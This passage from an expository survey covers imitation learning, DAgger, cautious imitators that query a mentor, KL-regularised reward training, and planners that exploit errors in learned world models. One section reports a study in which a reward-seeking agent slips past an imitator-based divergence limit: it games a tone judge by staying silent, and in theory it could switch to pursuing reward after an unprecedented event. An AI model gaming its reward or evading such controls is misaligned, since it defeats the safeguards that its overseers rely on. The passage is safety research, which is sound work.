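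It is less clear that the random-walk model's map was wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a much better map inside the network than its routes had suggested. They could read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections tested. They also edited this activity to encode the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the goal. The model then chose the right move from the new intersection in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit.

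Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the model's illegal moves to losing track of the taxi's position. The internal codes for different intersections overlap, and the signal for the true position becomes much weaker when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations were much more common in the map test (5.4%) than in ordinary rides (0.1%), and detours also lead to them. When the researchers strengthened the position signal, the share of successful rides in a harsh detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, though more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

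The shortest-route model did much worse on the same measures. Its position could be read with 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections, and it completed none of the rides in the harsh detour test. Vafa and colleagues' verdict therefore seems right for this model, which most resembles an imitator of an expert driver, but too severe for the one trained on random walks. In both models, ordinary rides hid the fault because they rarely reached the situations that exposed it.

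### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect the data missing from an expert's log. First the expert drives, and the learner fits a policy to his actions. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action he would have taken. The learner adds these labeled situations to all the earlier data, refits its policy and drives again.

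When the learner takes a wrong turn, it now gets a training example of how to recover. If it drifts 40 cm off centre, the porter labels that position with the steering he would use to get back. In world-model terms, the learner's mistakes turn off-path errors into on-path ones, and the porter's labels correct them.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the learner's policies has an error rate of at most

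$$\epsilon_N+O(1/T)$$

in the situations that policy itself reaches. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error rate of the single policy that would have done best over all $N$ rounds. This is the error rate the bound $uT\epsilon$ needs, so the extra cost no longer grows with the square of the horizon if mistakes are easy to undo. If they are not, $u$ can itself be as large as $T$, and the square returns.

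One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. An imitator trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the learner never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., an ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it imitated, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of getting free. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those situations with the actions it would take.

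DAgger still collects data only where the expert or the learner goes. If both always use the corridor, the data will contain nothing about the bridge. The learner must also be able to survive its mistakes. The racing game put a fallen kart back on the track, but a robot that falls down a stairwell can't be reset that way.

### Asking before acting

An imitator that can't afford such mistakes needs to ask for help before making them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose one for environments that never restart. It keeps a countable set of candidate models of the mentor's policy, weighted by how well they predicted the actions he chose himself. It ranks them by weight and takes seriously any candidate whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the *lowest* probability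 any of these top candidates gives:

$$\pi^i(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\text{top set}}\pi'(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a\pi^i(a\mid h).$$

If the candidates disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability $\theta$, the imitator asks the mentor to pick the action.

Suppose one top candidate predicts that the porter takes the corridor 90% of the time and the bridge 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The robot takes the corridor 60% of the time and the bridge 10%, and asks the porter the other 30% of the time. If any top candidate predicted that the porter never takes the bridge, the robot would never take it without asking.

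This rule limits how far events can depart from what the mentor would have brought about. As long as the mentor's true policy $\pi^m$ is in the top set, the imitator never picks an action itself with higher probability than the mentor would. With probability $\theta$ it queries the mentor, who then picks the action, so the total probability of action $a$ after history $h$ is at most $(1+\theta)\,\pi^m(a\mid h)$. Over $t$ steps, the log of the ratio of a history's probability under the imitator to its probability under the mentor is therefore at most the sum of the query probabilities.

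Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the *cubes* of these probabilities, even over an infinite run, is at most

$$s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $w$ the prior weight of the mentor's policy. It follows that the expected sum of the probabilities themselves over $t$ steps is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$. Their full bound on the divergence of the imitator's histories from the mentor's is

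$$\mathrm{KL}_t\le\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\log\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right).$$

The divergence per step therefore goes to zero. The bound assumes that the environment and the mentor do not react to who chose an action. It also applies only if the mentor's policy always stays in the top set, which happens with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

The guarantee is much weaker over a finite run than in the limit. With two actions, $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the mentor's policy stays in the top set with probability at least 99%. But $s$ is then about $5\times10^{15}$, so the theorem would allow the imitator to query at every step for longer than any robot will run. In practice the imitator may do much better. In a toy travel agency with 531,441 candidate policies, it made about 490 queries in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a decision. No clients quit over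 poor recommendations in 20 simulations.

The theorems hold in any environment that meets the assumption about who acts, because the imitator doesn't predict the environment. But they do assume realizability for the mentor, as the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues do. If the porter crosses the bridge only on calm days and all the robot's candidate models of the porter ignore wind, those models will settle on a single crossing rate for all weather, as the models of the ramp did. The robot will then sometimes cross in high wind, and will rarely ask first.

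### Staying close to an imitator

Designers also use imitators to restrain agents that seek reward. A common way to train a language model is to start with a network that imitates human text and then train it for reward, with a penalty for diverging from the imitator. If $\pi_0$ is the imitator's policy, $R$ the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy has the standard form, as derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026),

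$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

If the imitator gives an output zero probability, that probability stays at zero. But with $\lambda=0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The method therefore depends on the imitator giving very little probability to things the mentor would never do.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful imitator can't keep an agent from doing what the mentor wouldn't do in novel situations. The imitator has no data on what the mentor would do there, so it must leave many possibilities open, and an agent seeking reward can pick whichever earns the most. Training makes the imitator give probability to the actions the mentor takes, but it doesn't rule out every action he avoids. If he never takes an action and the imitator gives it a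 1% chance, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the mentor.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers all computable policies and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Any candidate policy has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event $E$ and then pursues reward as well as it can. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its prior weight is smaller by a factor of at most $2^{\Delta}$. No data can change the ratio of the two policies' weights until $E$ happens. The same was true of the pessimistic agent's warning models, but the twins are dangerous to follow.

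After $E$, at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief is in hypotheses that predict reward-seeking. An agent can therefore switch to reward-seeking and continue indefinitely while its total divergence from the imitator stays at about $\Delta$ bits. If $E$ and the reward are simple to describe, $\Delta$ can be small. The argument holds even if the mentor behaves well and the imitator has more training data. With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

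Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in an experiment where the language model Mixtral played a student and the agent played a teacher. The agent earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's by at most 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens (pieces of text).

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also stayed silent, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence was so predictable that continuing it added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward silence with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

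A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 almost certain. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably diverged further from human teachers than from the imitator. In longer episodes with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

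The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily get an imitator to switch to simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test the claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple. Mixtral is also not the ideal Bayesian imitator described in the theorem, and a teacher staying silent is a mild failure.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that queries its mentor. As long as the mentor's true policy is among this imitator's top candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor would. Any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the mentor. But nobody knows yet how to approximate this imitator well on real hardware. In the extreme case, its top candidates differ so much that every action gets zero probability, and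 the agent can only ask for help.

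## Planners that exploit errors in a learned model

An imitator mostly stays where its mentor went, so errors elsewhere do it little harm. A planner compares many courses of action, including ones nobody has tried, and picks the one its model scores highest. In case A, one large error led the robot onto the bridge. When a planner searches through many plans, small random errors are enough to mislead it, because the search selects plans whose scores those errors raise.

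### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose the robot compares $n$ plans that are all equally good. Each has the true value $V$, and the model's estimate for plan $i$ is

$$\hat V_i=V+e_i,$$

where the errors $e_i$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each estimate is right on average. But the plan with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error, so the robot overrates the plan it picks. On average it does so by about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 plans, $2.5\sigma$ for 100 and $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000. If every plan would deliver 80% of the parcels and $\sigma$ is 5 points, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will appear to deliver 96%. Bidders in auctions face the same effect, which economists call the winner's curse: the highest of many honest guesses is probably too high.

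Because real plans differ in quality, searching does some good. Suppose the true values of 100 plans have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, as the errors in their estimates. The chosen plan will look about $3.5\sigma$ better than the average plan, and on average half of that lead is real. With 1,000 plans, the real part grows from $1.8\sigma$ to $2.3\sigma$. So if all the estimates are equally reliable, searching longer makes the planner overestimate its chosen plan by more, but it doesn't lead to worse choices.

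Some estimates are less reliable than others because the data cover some options less well. Suppose five busy routes each deliver 80% of their parcels and five rarely used routes each deliver 75%. If each busy route has about 1,600 recorded trips and each rarely used route has 16, the standard errors are about 1 point and 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates will belong to one of the rarely used, worse routes about 79% of the time. With 50 rarely used routes instead of five, this is almost certain. A wider search makes the choice worse in this case because it adds options whose estimates are mostly noise.

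Assuming independent errors overstates the effect for plans that share most of their steps, because they also share most of their errors. But many planners improve a plan gradually, which can lead them to the errors. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes such an optimiser repeatedly returning to action sequences for which the model's error is favourable. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the resulting plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an image classifier.

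### When a model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if the world follows the transition model $T$, which gives the probability of each next state. For a given task and set of policies, two models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

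If $T$ is the true environment and $T'$ the agent's model, the agent's model ranks this pair of policies in reverse.

An error in the model does not always change how it ranks policies. Suppose the robot can only choose how often to take the bridge instead of the corridor. Through the corridor, 80% of deliveries succeed. Over the bridge, 95% succeed in reality, but the model predicts 85%. Taking the bridge more often increases successful deliveries both in reality and in the model, so the model ranks every policy correctly despite its 10-point error.

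The paper proves that two models are exploitable on any policy set with enough room to vary every action probability slightly in any direction, unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the proof, if the models disagree anywhere about which direction is an improvement, some small change to a policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. The models then rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If the models agree about the direction everywhere, they rank all policies the same way.

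Adding a goods lift to the example is enough to create a reversed pair:

| | Corridor | Lift | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Model | 80% | 82% | 85% |

The model still ranks the three routes correctly, but it wrongly ranks tossing a coin between the corridor and the bridge above always taking the lift. In reality the lift delivers 90% and the coin toss 87.5%, while in the model the lift delivers 82% and the coin toss 82.5%. This reversal makes the model exploitable, yet a planner using it would take the bridge every time, which is also the best policy in reality.

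Exploitability means that a reversed pair exists somewhere in the set, but a planner may still choose the right policy. Reversed pairs can occur even among good policies, because the theorem still holds for a set that contains only nearly optimal ones. Limiting the planner to a short list of policies can remove reversed pairs, as it would with the three routes here, but nobody knows a general condition for when a finite list is safe.

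Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also asks when the two models can disagree about a pair by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ in each direction. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of next states. The safe horizon is then

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

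An agent that discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step has an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If this horizon is at most $H$, no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ in both directions.

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the safe horizon is $(2+\sqrt{400})/2=11$ steps. So if a model's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point, an agent can use it to look about 11 steps ahead and be safe to within one step's full reward. A model 100 times as accurate extends the horizon only to 101 steps. If the designer keeps $\delta=0.01$ and plans over 100 steps, the formula allows reversals of about 50, half of the available reward. The bound is tight because some pairs of models reach it, but a particular pair may have much smaller reversals.

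An agent cannot determine $\delta$ from its record, because $\delta$ also covers situations the agent has never met. In case A, the bridge alone makes $\delta$ equal to 0.65, so the safe horizon for $\varepsilon=1$ is 2.2 steps, however accurate the model is everywhere else.

### What restricting the search does

A designer can make a bad choice less likely by giving the planner fewer policies to choose from. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) prove that if $D$ is the model's largest error about the value of any permitted policy, the planner's choice is at most $2D$ worse than the best permitted policy. This is because the model can overrate the chosen policy by $D$ and underrate the best one by $D$. A larger set of policies can include better ones, but it can also increase $D$.

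One experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently on a target. The experimenters fitted a neural network to 40,000 recorded episodes and trained policies entirely inside that learned model. The policies were also neural networks, with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. More units allow more intricate behaviour. Averaged over 40 runs, larger policies kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they scored worse in the actual environment.

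Arumugam and colleagues found a similar pattern in small random environments when they discounted the future more heavily or planned for some random actions. A moderate restriction worked best, and the best amount fell as more data improved the model.

### Planners in simulated tasks

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, examined what plans look like when they exploit errors in a learned model. They trained models on 500 recorded episodes for each of five simulated tasks. At every planning step, their planner used the learned model to compare 200 or 500 action sequences.

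In one task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The planner often failed by choosing actions that, according to the model, would send the ball up through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted a collision there for ordinary action sequences, but the planner's search found a sequence for which it predicted none. A test on ordinary sequences would therefore have missed the fault.

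Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it then got. A planner that used the true simulator as its model rarely overestimated the reward, but planners with learned models often did. The worst case was a humanoid figure, whose planner found actions that let it float in mid-air in the model and overestimated the reward at almost every step. In the other four tasks, the models were good, and exploitation was frequent but usually mild. The most common difference between predicted and actual reward was zero, and the agents earned only slightly less than with the true simulator.

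Prediction error was a poor guide to how well a planner would do. Training the models to predict further ahead kept reducing their error on test data, but in two tasks, including the ball and cup, very long training horizons reduced the reward. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports a related problem with physical robots that planned by predicting camera images. Their planners could exploit errors in the model and the reward, which made performance inconsistent.

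He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, traced such errors to the training data's coverage. MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by searching in a learned model. This model predicts rewards, the values of positions and MuZero's own choices, but not what the board or screen will look like next. The researchers trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the video game Breakout. For each sampled situation, they listed every action sequence of four or eight steps and measured the model's error in predicting its total reward. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

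Next, He and colleagues let the agents search freely, giving every action equal priority. With the learned model, free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two environments. MuZero normally avoids this failure because a second network, trained on its past choices, steers the search towards actions it already tends to choose. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that this kept the search among plans the model predicted more accurately. So MuZero plans well partly because it rarely searches unfamiliar plans. The error measure doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so these results show where the model is unreliable but not that it is usually too optimistic there.

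### Robot and video world models

Many recent world models take a camera image and a robot's intended movements and generate video of what should happen next. Designers use these models to compare policies before trying them on a robot, and increasingly to train policies.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence of exploitation. It tests planners on publicly released models that predict a compressed form of the camera image. On both tasks, as one widely used planner kept searching, the predicted cost of its plan kept falling while the true cost stopped falling or rose. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of the bad plans.

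Other studies run fixed policies in a model and compare the predicted success rates with actual ones. *WorldGym* (2025) tested a policy that had supplied some of the model's training data, and the predictions were close to the actual rates on one set of tasks. When the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions, the model greatly overestimated its success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that its comparison models often overestimated success on physical robots because their videos looked plausible even when the actions were poor.

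*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the size of this bias against a simulator. In 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy, an ordinary model sometimes showed a failed grasp as a success. The line that best fits its predictions is

$$\text{predicted success}=0.919\times\text{actual success}+0.087 .$$

It therefore overrates a policy by almost 9 points if the policy always fails, but by only about 2 points if it succeeds 80% of the time. DreamTrue's training method cut the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1. *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives an example of an error that a fixed set of test conditions can miss. After somebody moved a basket, a policy's actual success collapsed, but the model kept predicting high success.

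Models can also be too pessimistic about good policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared eight policies in a simulator and in two world models. A publicly available video model, retrained for these tasks, underrated the three best policies:

| Success in the simulator | Underestimate | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 18.3 points | 66.7% |

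The world model ranks the best of the three policies last. A designer who relied on that ranking would discard the best policy and, as in case B, might never learn of the mistake. The paper's own model ranked all eight policies correctly and was never off by more than 7 points.

Several models do much better than these examples suggest. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success across six general-purpose robot policies and 540 evaluations. *WoVR+* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 across six pairs of policy and task, each with 120 real runs, and *PlayWorld* (2026) found one of 0.88. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also found strong correlations in tests with new backgrounds and distracting objects. When the policies had to handle new objects, they all did badly, which made them harder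 to tell apart.

These results support using world models to rank existing policies, but they are weaker evidence that a planner can trust the same models. The six general-purpose policies came from a public leaderboard, and *WoVR+* made its comparison before training any policy in the model, so no optimiser had had a chance to exploit the models' errors. Correlation is also unaffected by constant bias, so if a model overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, its estimates would still have a correlation of 1 with the real rates.

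Training in an imperfect world model can still improve a policy, though the model's errors can reduce the gain. *HaWMPO* (2026) trained a world model once, froze it and then trained robot policies in it. Its method, which tries to account for invented outcomes in the model's predictions, reached an average success rate of 63.7% in a standard simulator, 15 points above the original policy. A method without this safeguard gained about 8 points.

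### Online and offline planning

The consequences of exploiting model errors depend on whether the agent tries its plans in the real environment while it can still learn from the results. An online agent does, so it corrects overrated plans one failure at a time, as the robot does in case A. It stops trying new plans when none looks better than one it has already tested. The remaining errors are mostly about plans that look too poor to try.

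*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses this correction as a training method. The method runs the planner's action sequences in the true simulator, records the resulting states, and retrains the model on them. It resembles DAgger, but uses correct next states from the simulator instead of correct actions from an expert.

An offline agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try anything until somebody deploys it. It can simulate a million crossings of the bridge, and about 95% of them will succeed, because the outcomes come from the same model that overestimates the bridge's success rate. Checking predictions against simulated trips therefore cannot reveal the error. If the log contains no crossings, there is no evidence against the model's estimate until the robot starts work. The robot then sends every parcel over the bridge on its first day, so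 a prediction check can detect the error only after the robot has acted on it.

A policy trained in a frozen simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors. *WoVR* (2026) warns that errors build up when a policy and a world model each take the other's outputs as input, and that the policy can learn to exploit them. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), WoVR starts imagined runs from chosen key frames, so that errors have fewer steps to grow, and updates the world model along with the policy.

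### Keeping the planner close to its data

Offline methods usually try to stop the planner from relying on parts of the model that the log does not support. A common tool is an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random values and learn from the same data in different orders.

The simplest use of an ensemble is to average its predictions. If five networks make independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has an error of $0.45\sigma$, and a planner overrates the best-looking of 100 equally good plans by $1.1\sigma$ instead of $2.5\sigma$. But networks trained on the same data also share errors. If half the variance of each network's error is shared, five networks reduce the overrating only to $1.9\sigma$, and adding more cannot reduce it below about $1.8\sigma$. In the ball-and-cup task, Lutter and colleagues found that an ensemble doubled the reward for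 one type of model, but they still concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

Another use is to penalise plans on which the networks disagree. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty $u$ from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Suppose the networks predict 95% for the bridge on average but disagree by 20 points. With $\lambda=1$, the bridge scores 75%, so the robot stays in the corridor.

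MOReL, another method from 2020, sets a threshold for uncertainty about a transition. Above that threshold, the planner's model sends the agent to an imaginary stop state that it can never leave. A plan that crosses the bridge then loses all the reward the robot could have collected afterwards.

Many methods also keep their imagined runs, or rollouts, short, starting each one from a recorded state and stopping after a few steps. Model errors can compound over a long rollout. A short rollout limits this growth and keeps the agent close to the recorded states.

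The penalty, the stop state and the short rollout protect the planner by returning it to familiar states, which recreates case B. The bridge scores 75% under MOPO's rule whether it delivers 30% of parcels or 95%, so the robot gets no data that would distinguish the two. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off. If the designer sets it too strictly, the agent loses imagined runs it could have learned from. If the designer sets it too loosely, the agent trains on situations where the model's predictions are unreliable.

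A planner can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the model predicts 95% for each of 100 untried shortcuts, but the true figure for each is 30%. The networks disagree by 20 points about 99 of them but happen to disagree by only 5 about the last one. The penalty lowers the 99 to 75% and the last to 90%, so the robot takes the last shortcut. By maximising predicted reward minus estimated uncertainty, it has selected a plan whose uncertainty is underestimated. A larger $\lambda$ would exclude this shortcut, but also more of the good shortcuts. If all the networks share an error and agree completely, no value of $\lambda$ helps.

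### When the true dynamics make things worse

If exploitation were the main problem for offline methods, a perfect model should solve it. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. They replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. The table shows average scores for MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty, and RAVL, the method Sims and colleagues propose. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

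| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
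| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so every penalty based on it becomes zero and all methods that use such penalties reduce to the same procedure. That procedure's performance collapsed on five of the nine datasets. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which fits the results on Walker2d and most of those on Hopper, but scores on HalfCheetah mostly did not drop.

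The fault lies in the short rollouts. Because a rollout stops after $k$ steps, the agent needs an estimate of what it could still earn from there. It learns these estimates, called values, by repeatedly applying the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

which sets the value of an action $a$ in state $s$ to its reward $r$ plus the discounted value of continuing from the next state $s'$. Suppose the robot's rollouts last ten steps, and the nearest recorded position to a loading bay is exactly ten steps away. The robot can reach the bay only on the last step of a rollout, so it never imagines doing anything there and never updates the bay's value. If its network happens to give the bay a value of 50 when the truth is 0, the update passes $0.99\times50$ back to the position just before it, and from there to earlier ones. Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states.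 The agent picks actions with high values, so it heads for the states whose values are most overestimated.

The researchers confirmed the explanation in a small artificial environment with ten-step rollouts. Even with a perfect model, the agent learned to ignore the reward and head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the researchers filled in the correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned a good policy. On the benchmark, rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ to explain the inflated values, but those in the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. RAVL prevents the collapse by training several value networks and using the lowest estimate.

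Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties helped by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high in the same distant regions as edge-of-reach states. Pessimistic methods' good scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that planners were exploiting errors in the dynamics. But edge-of-reach states cannot explain the ball that passed through the cup, because Lutter and colleagues' planner used no value estimates beyond the end of its plans. Sims and colleagues also point out that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and that both problems may occur together elsewhere. In both problems, an agent maximises over estimates that are never corrected by its data.

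### Offline learning without pessimism

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue that offline agents need not be pessimistic. Their simplest example is a bandit with two arms. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which gives a reward half the time. The predictions of an ensemble trained on this log differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first, so an agent that penalizes this disagreement heavily enough always chooses the first arm, regardless of the second arm's reward.

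Their alternative is to train a policy that does well on average across all the models in the ensemble and responds to what it observes after deployment. This agent tries the second arm briefly and then commits to whichever is better. Suppose it has 100 pulls and spends the first ten on the second arm. If that arm gives a reward 20% of the time, the agent collects three fewer rewards on average than if it had used only the first arm. If the second arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent collects 30 more. The penalised agent misses this gain because it stays with the first arm to avoid the smaller loss.

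NEUBAY, their method for larger tasks, uses long rollouts to control overestimated values. The value estimate at the end of an $H$-step rollout is weighted by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this weight is 0.95 after five steps but less than 0.01 after 500, so in a long rollout most of the total comes from predicted rewards instead of an untested value. To limit model errors, NEUBAY stops a rollout when the networks' disagreement passes a threshold. It then uses its value estimate for the remaining return, whereas MOReL would send the agent to a stop state. NEUBAY therefore still depends on an uncertainty estimate, but it does not lower the expected reward because of uncertainty.

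Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and beat the best previous results on seven. Its rollouts usually lasted 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. It did best where the log came from poor policies, or from middling ones with moderate coverage. Such logs often lack the best actions, and an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions has little chance of finding them.

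The bandit agent has an advantage because it makes its mistakes after deployment, when it can observe the results. This works when a bad arm loses the agent only a few rewards, but not when the agent can fall into a trap, such as a bridge that collapses on the first crossing.

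## Errors that persist even when the agent tests its own model

An agent that survives its mistakes can keep learning but may still learn the wrong thing. The robot in case B stays wrong about the bridge because it never tries it. Other agents try every action repeatedly and still end up with a false model, because none of the hypotheses they can consider is true. Some even keep their model after comparing it with a better one.

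### Perfect fit and best fit

For a single agent, a self-confirming equilibrium is a policy and a belief that meet two conditions. The policy is optimal given the belief, and the belief correctly predicts the results of every action the policy takes, though it may be wrong about other actions. Case B meets both conditions. Battigalli introduced the concept in 1987, and Fudenberg and Levine introduced it independently in 1993 (Formenti, 2026, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*). They developed it for games, in which a player's beliefs are about what the other players do.

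Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, drop the requirement that predictions be correct. Their agent has a set $\Theta$ of hypotheses, possibly all false, and believes whichever fits best. If the policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ a fraction $\pi(a)$ of the time, the best-fitting hypotheses are

$$\Theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

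The sum is the expected evidence per step against hypothesis $\theta$, which also determines what a prediction check can detect. A policy $\pi$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives all its weight to hypotheses in $\Theta^*(\pi)$. When the sum is zero for those hypotheses, the equilibrium is self-confirming. When it is positive, the agent keeps seeing results that none of its hypotheses predicts properly, and it keeps believing the one that fits them best.

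The definition of a Berk-Nash equilibrium is circular because the policy determines the data, the data determine the best hypothesis, and that hypothesis determines the policy. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. The converse fails because the agent may be unable to reach some equilibria from any ordinary starting belief.

Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, gives an example in which a worker chooses an effort $a$ of 0, 1, 2 or 3 each day. His team's output averages $(a+b)\,\omega$, where $b$ is his own ability and $\omega$ is his teammate's, and he earns the output minus $a^2/2$. The true values are $b=1$ and $\omega=3$, but the worker is certain that $b=2$ and considers 1, 2 and 3 as possible values of $\omega$. His best effort equals whichever value of $\omega$ he settles on.

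Suppose he chooses effort 2. Output then averages $(2+1)\times3=9$. His three hypotheses predict 4, 8 and 12, so $\omega=2$ fits best, and under that hypothesis effort 2 is optimal. He therefore stays there and earns 7 a day, although effort 3 would earn him 7.5.

The worker's observations reveal his error. His output always averages one unit more than he expects. His performance reviews average $b^2$, so he expects an average of 4 and gets 1. With the noise in Ba's example (variance 1 for output and 2 for reviews), each day gives an average of $1/2+9/4=2.75$ nats of evidence against his model. The likelihood ratio in favour of the truth typically reaches 20 in a day or two. But the worker compares only hypotheses that agree about his own ability, so he never uses that evidence to question it.

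### When experiments don't help

If the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, an agent that keeps experimenting will eventually correct its self-confirming errors. A false hypothesis must be wrong about some action, and every trial of that action adds evidence against the hypothesis. In case B, a robot that crossed the bridge now and then would eventually correct its estimate.

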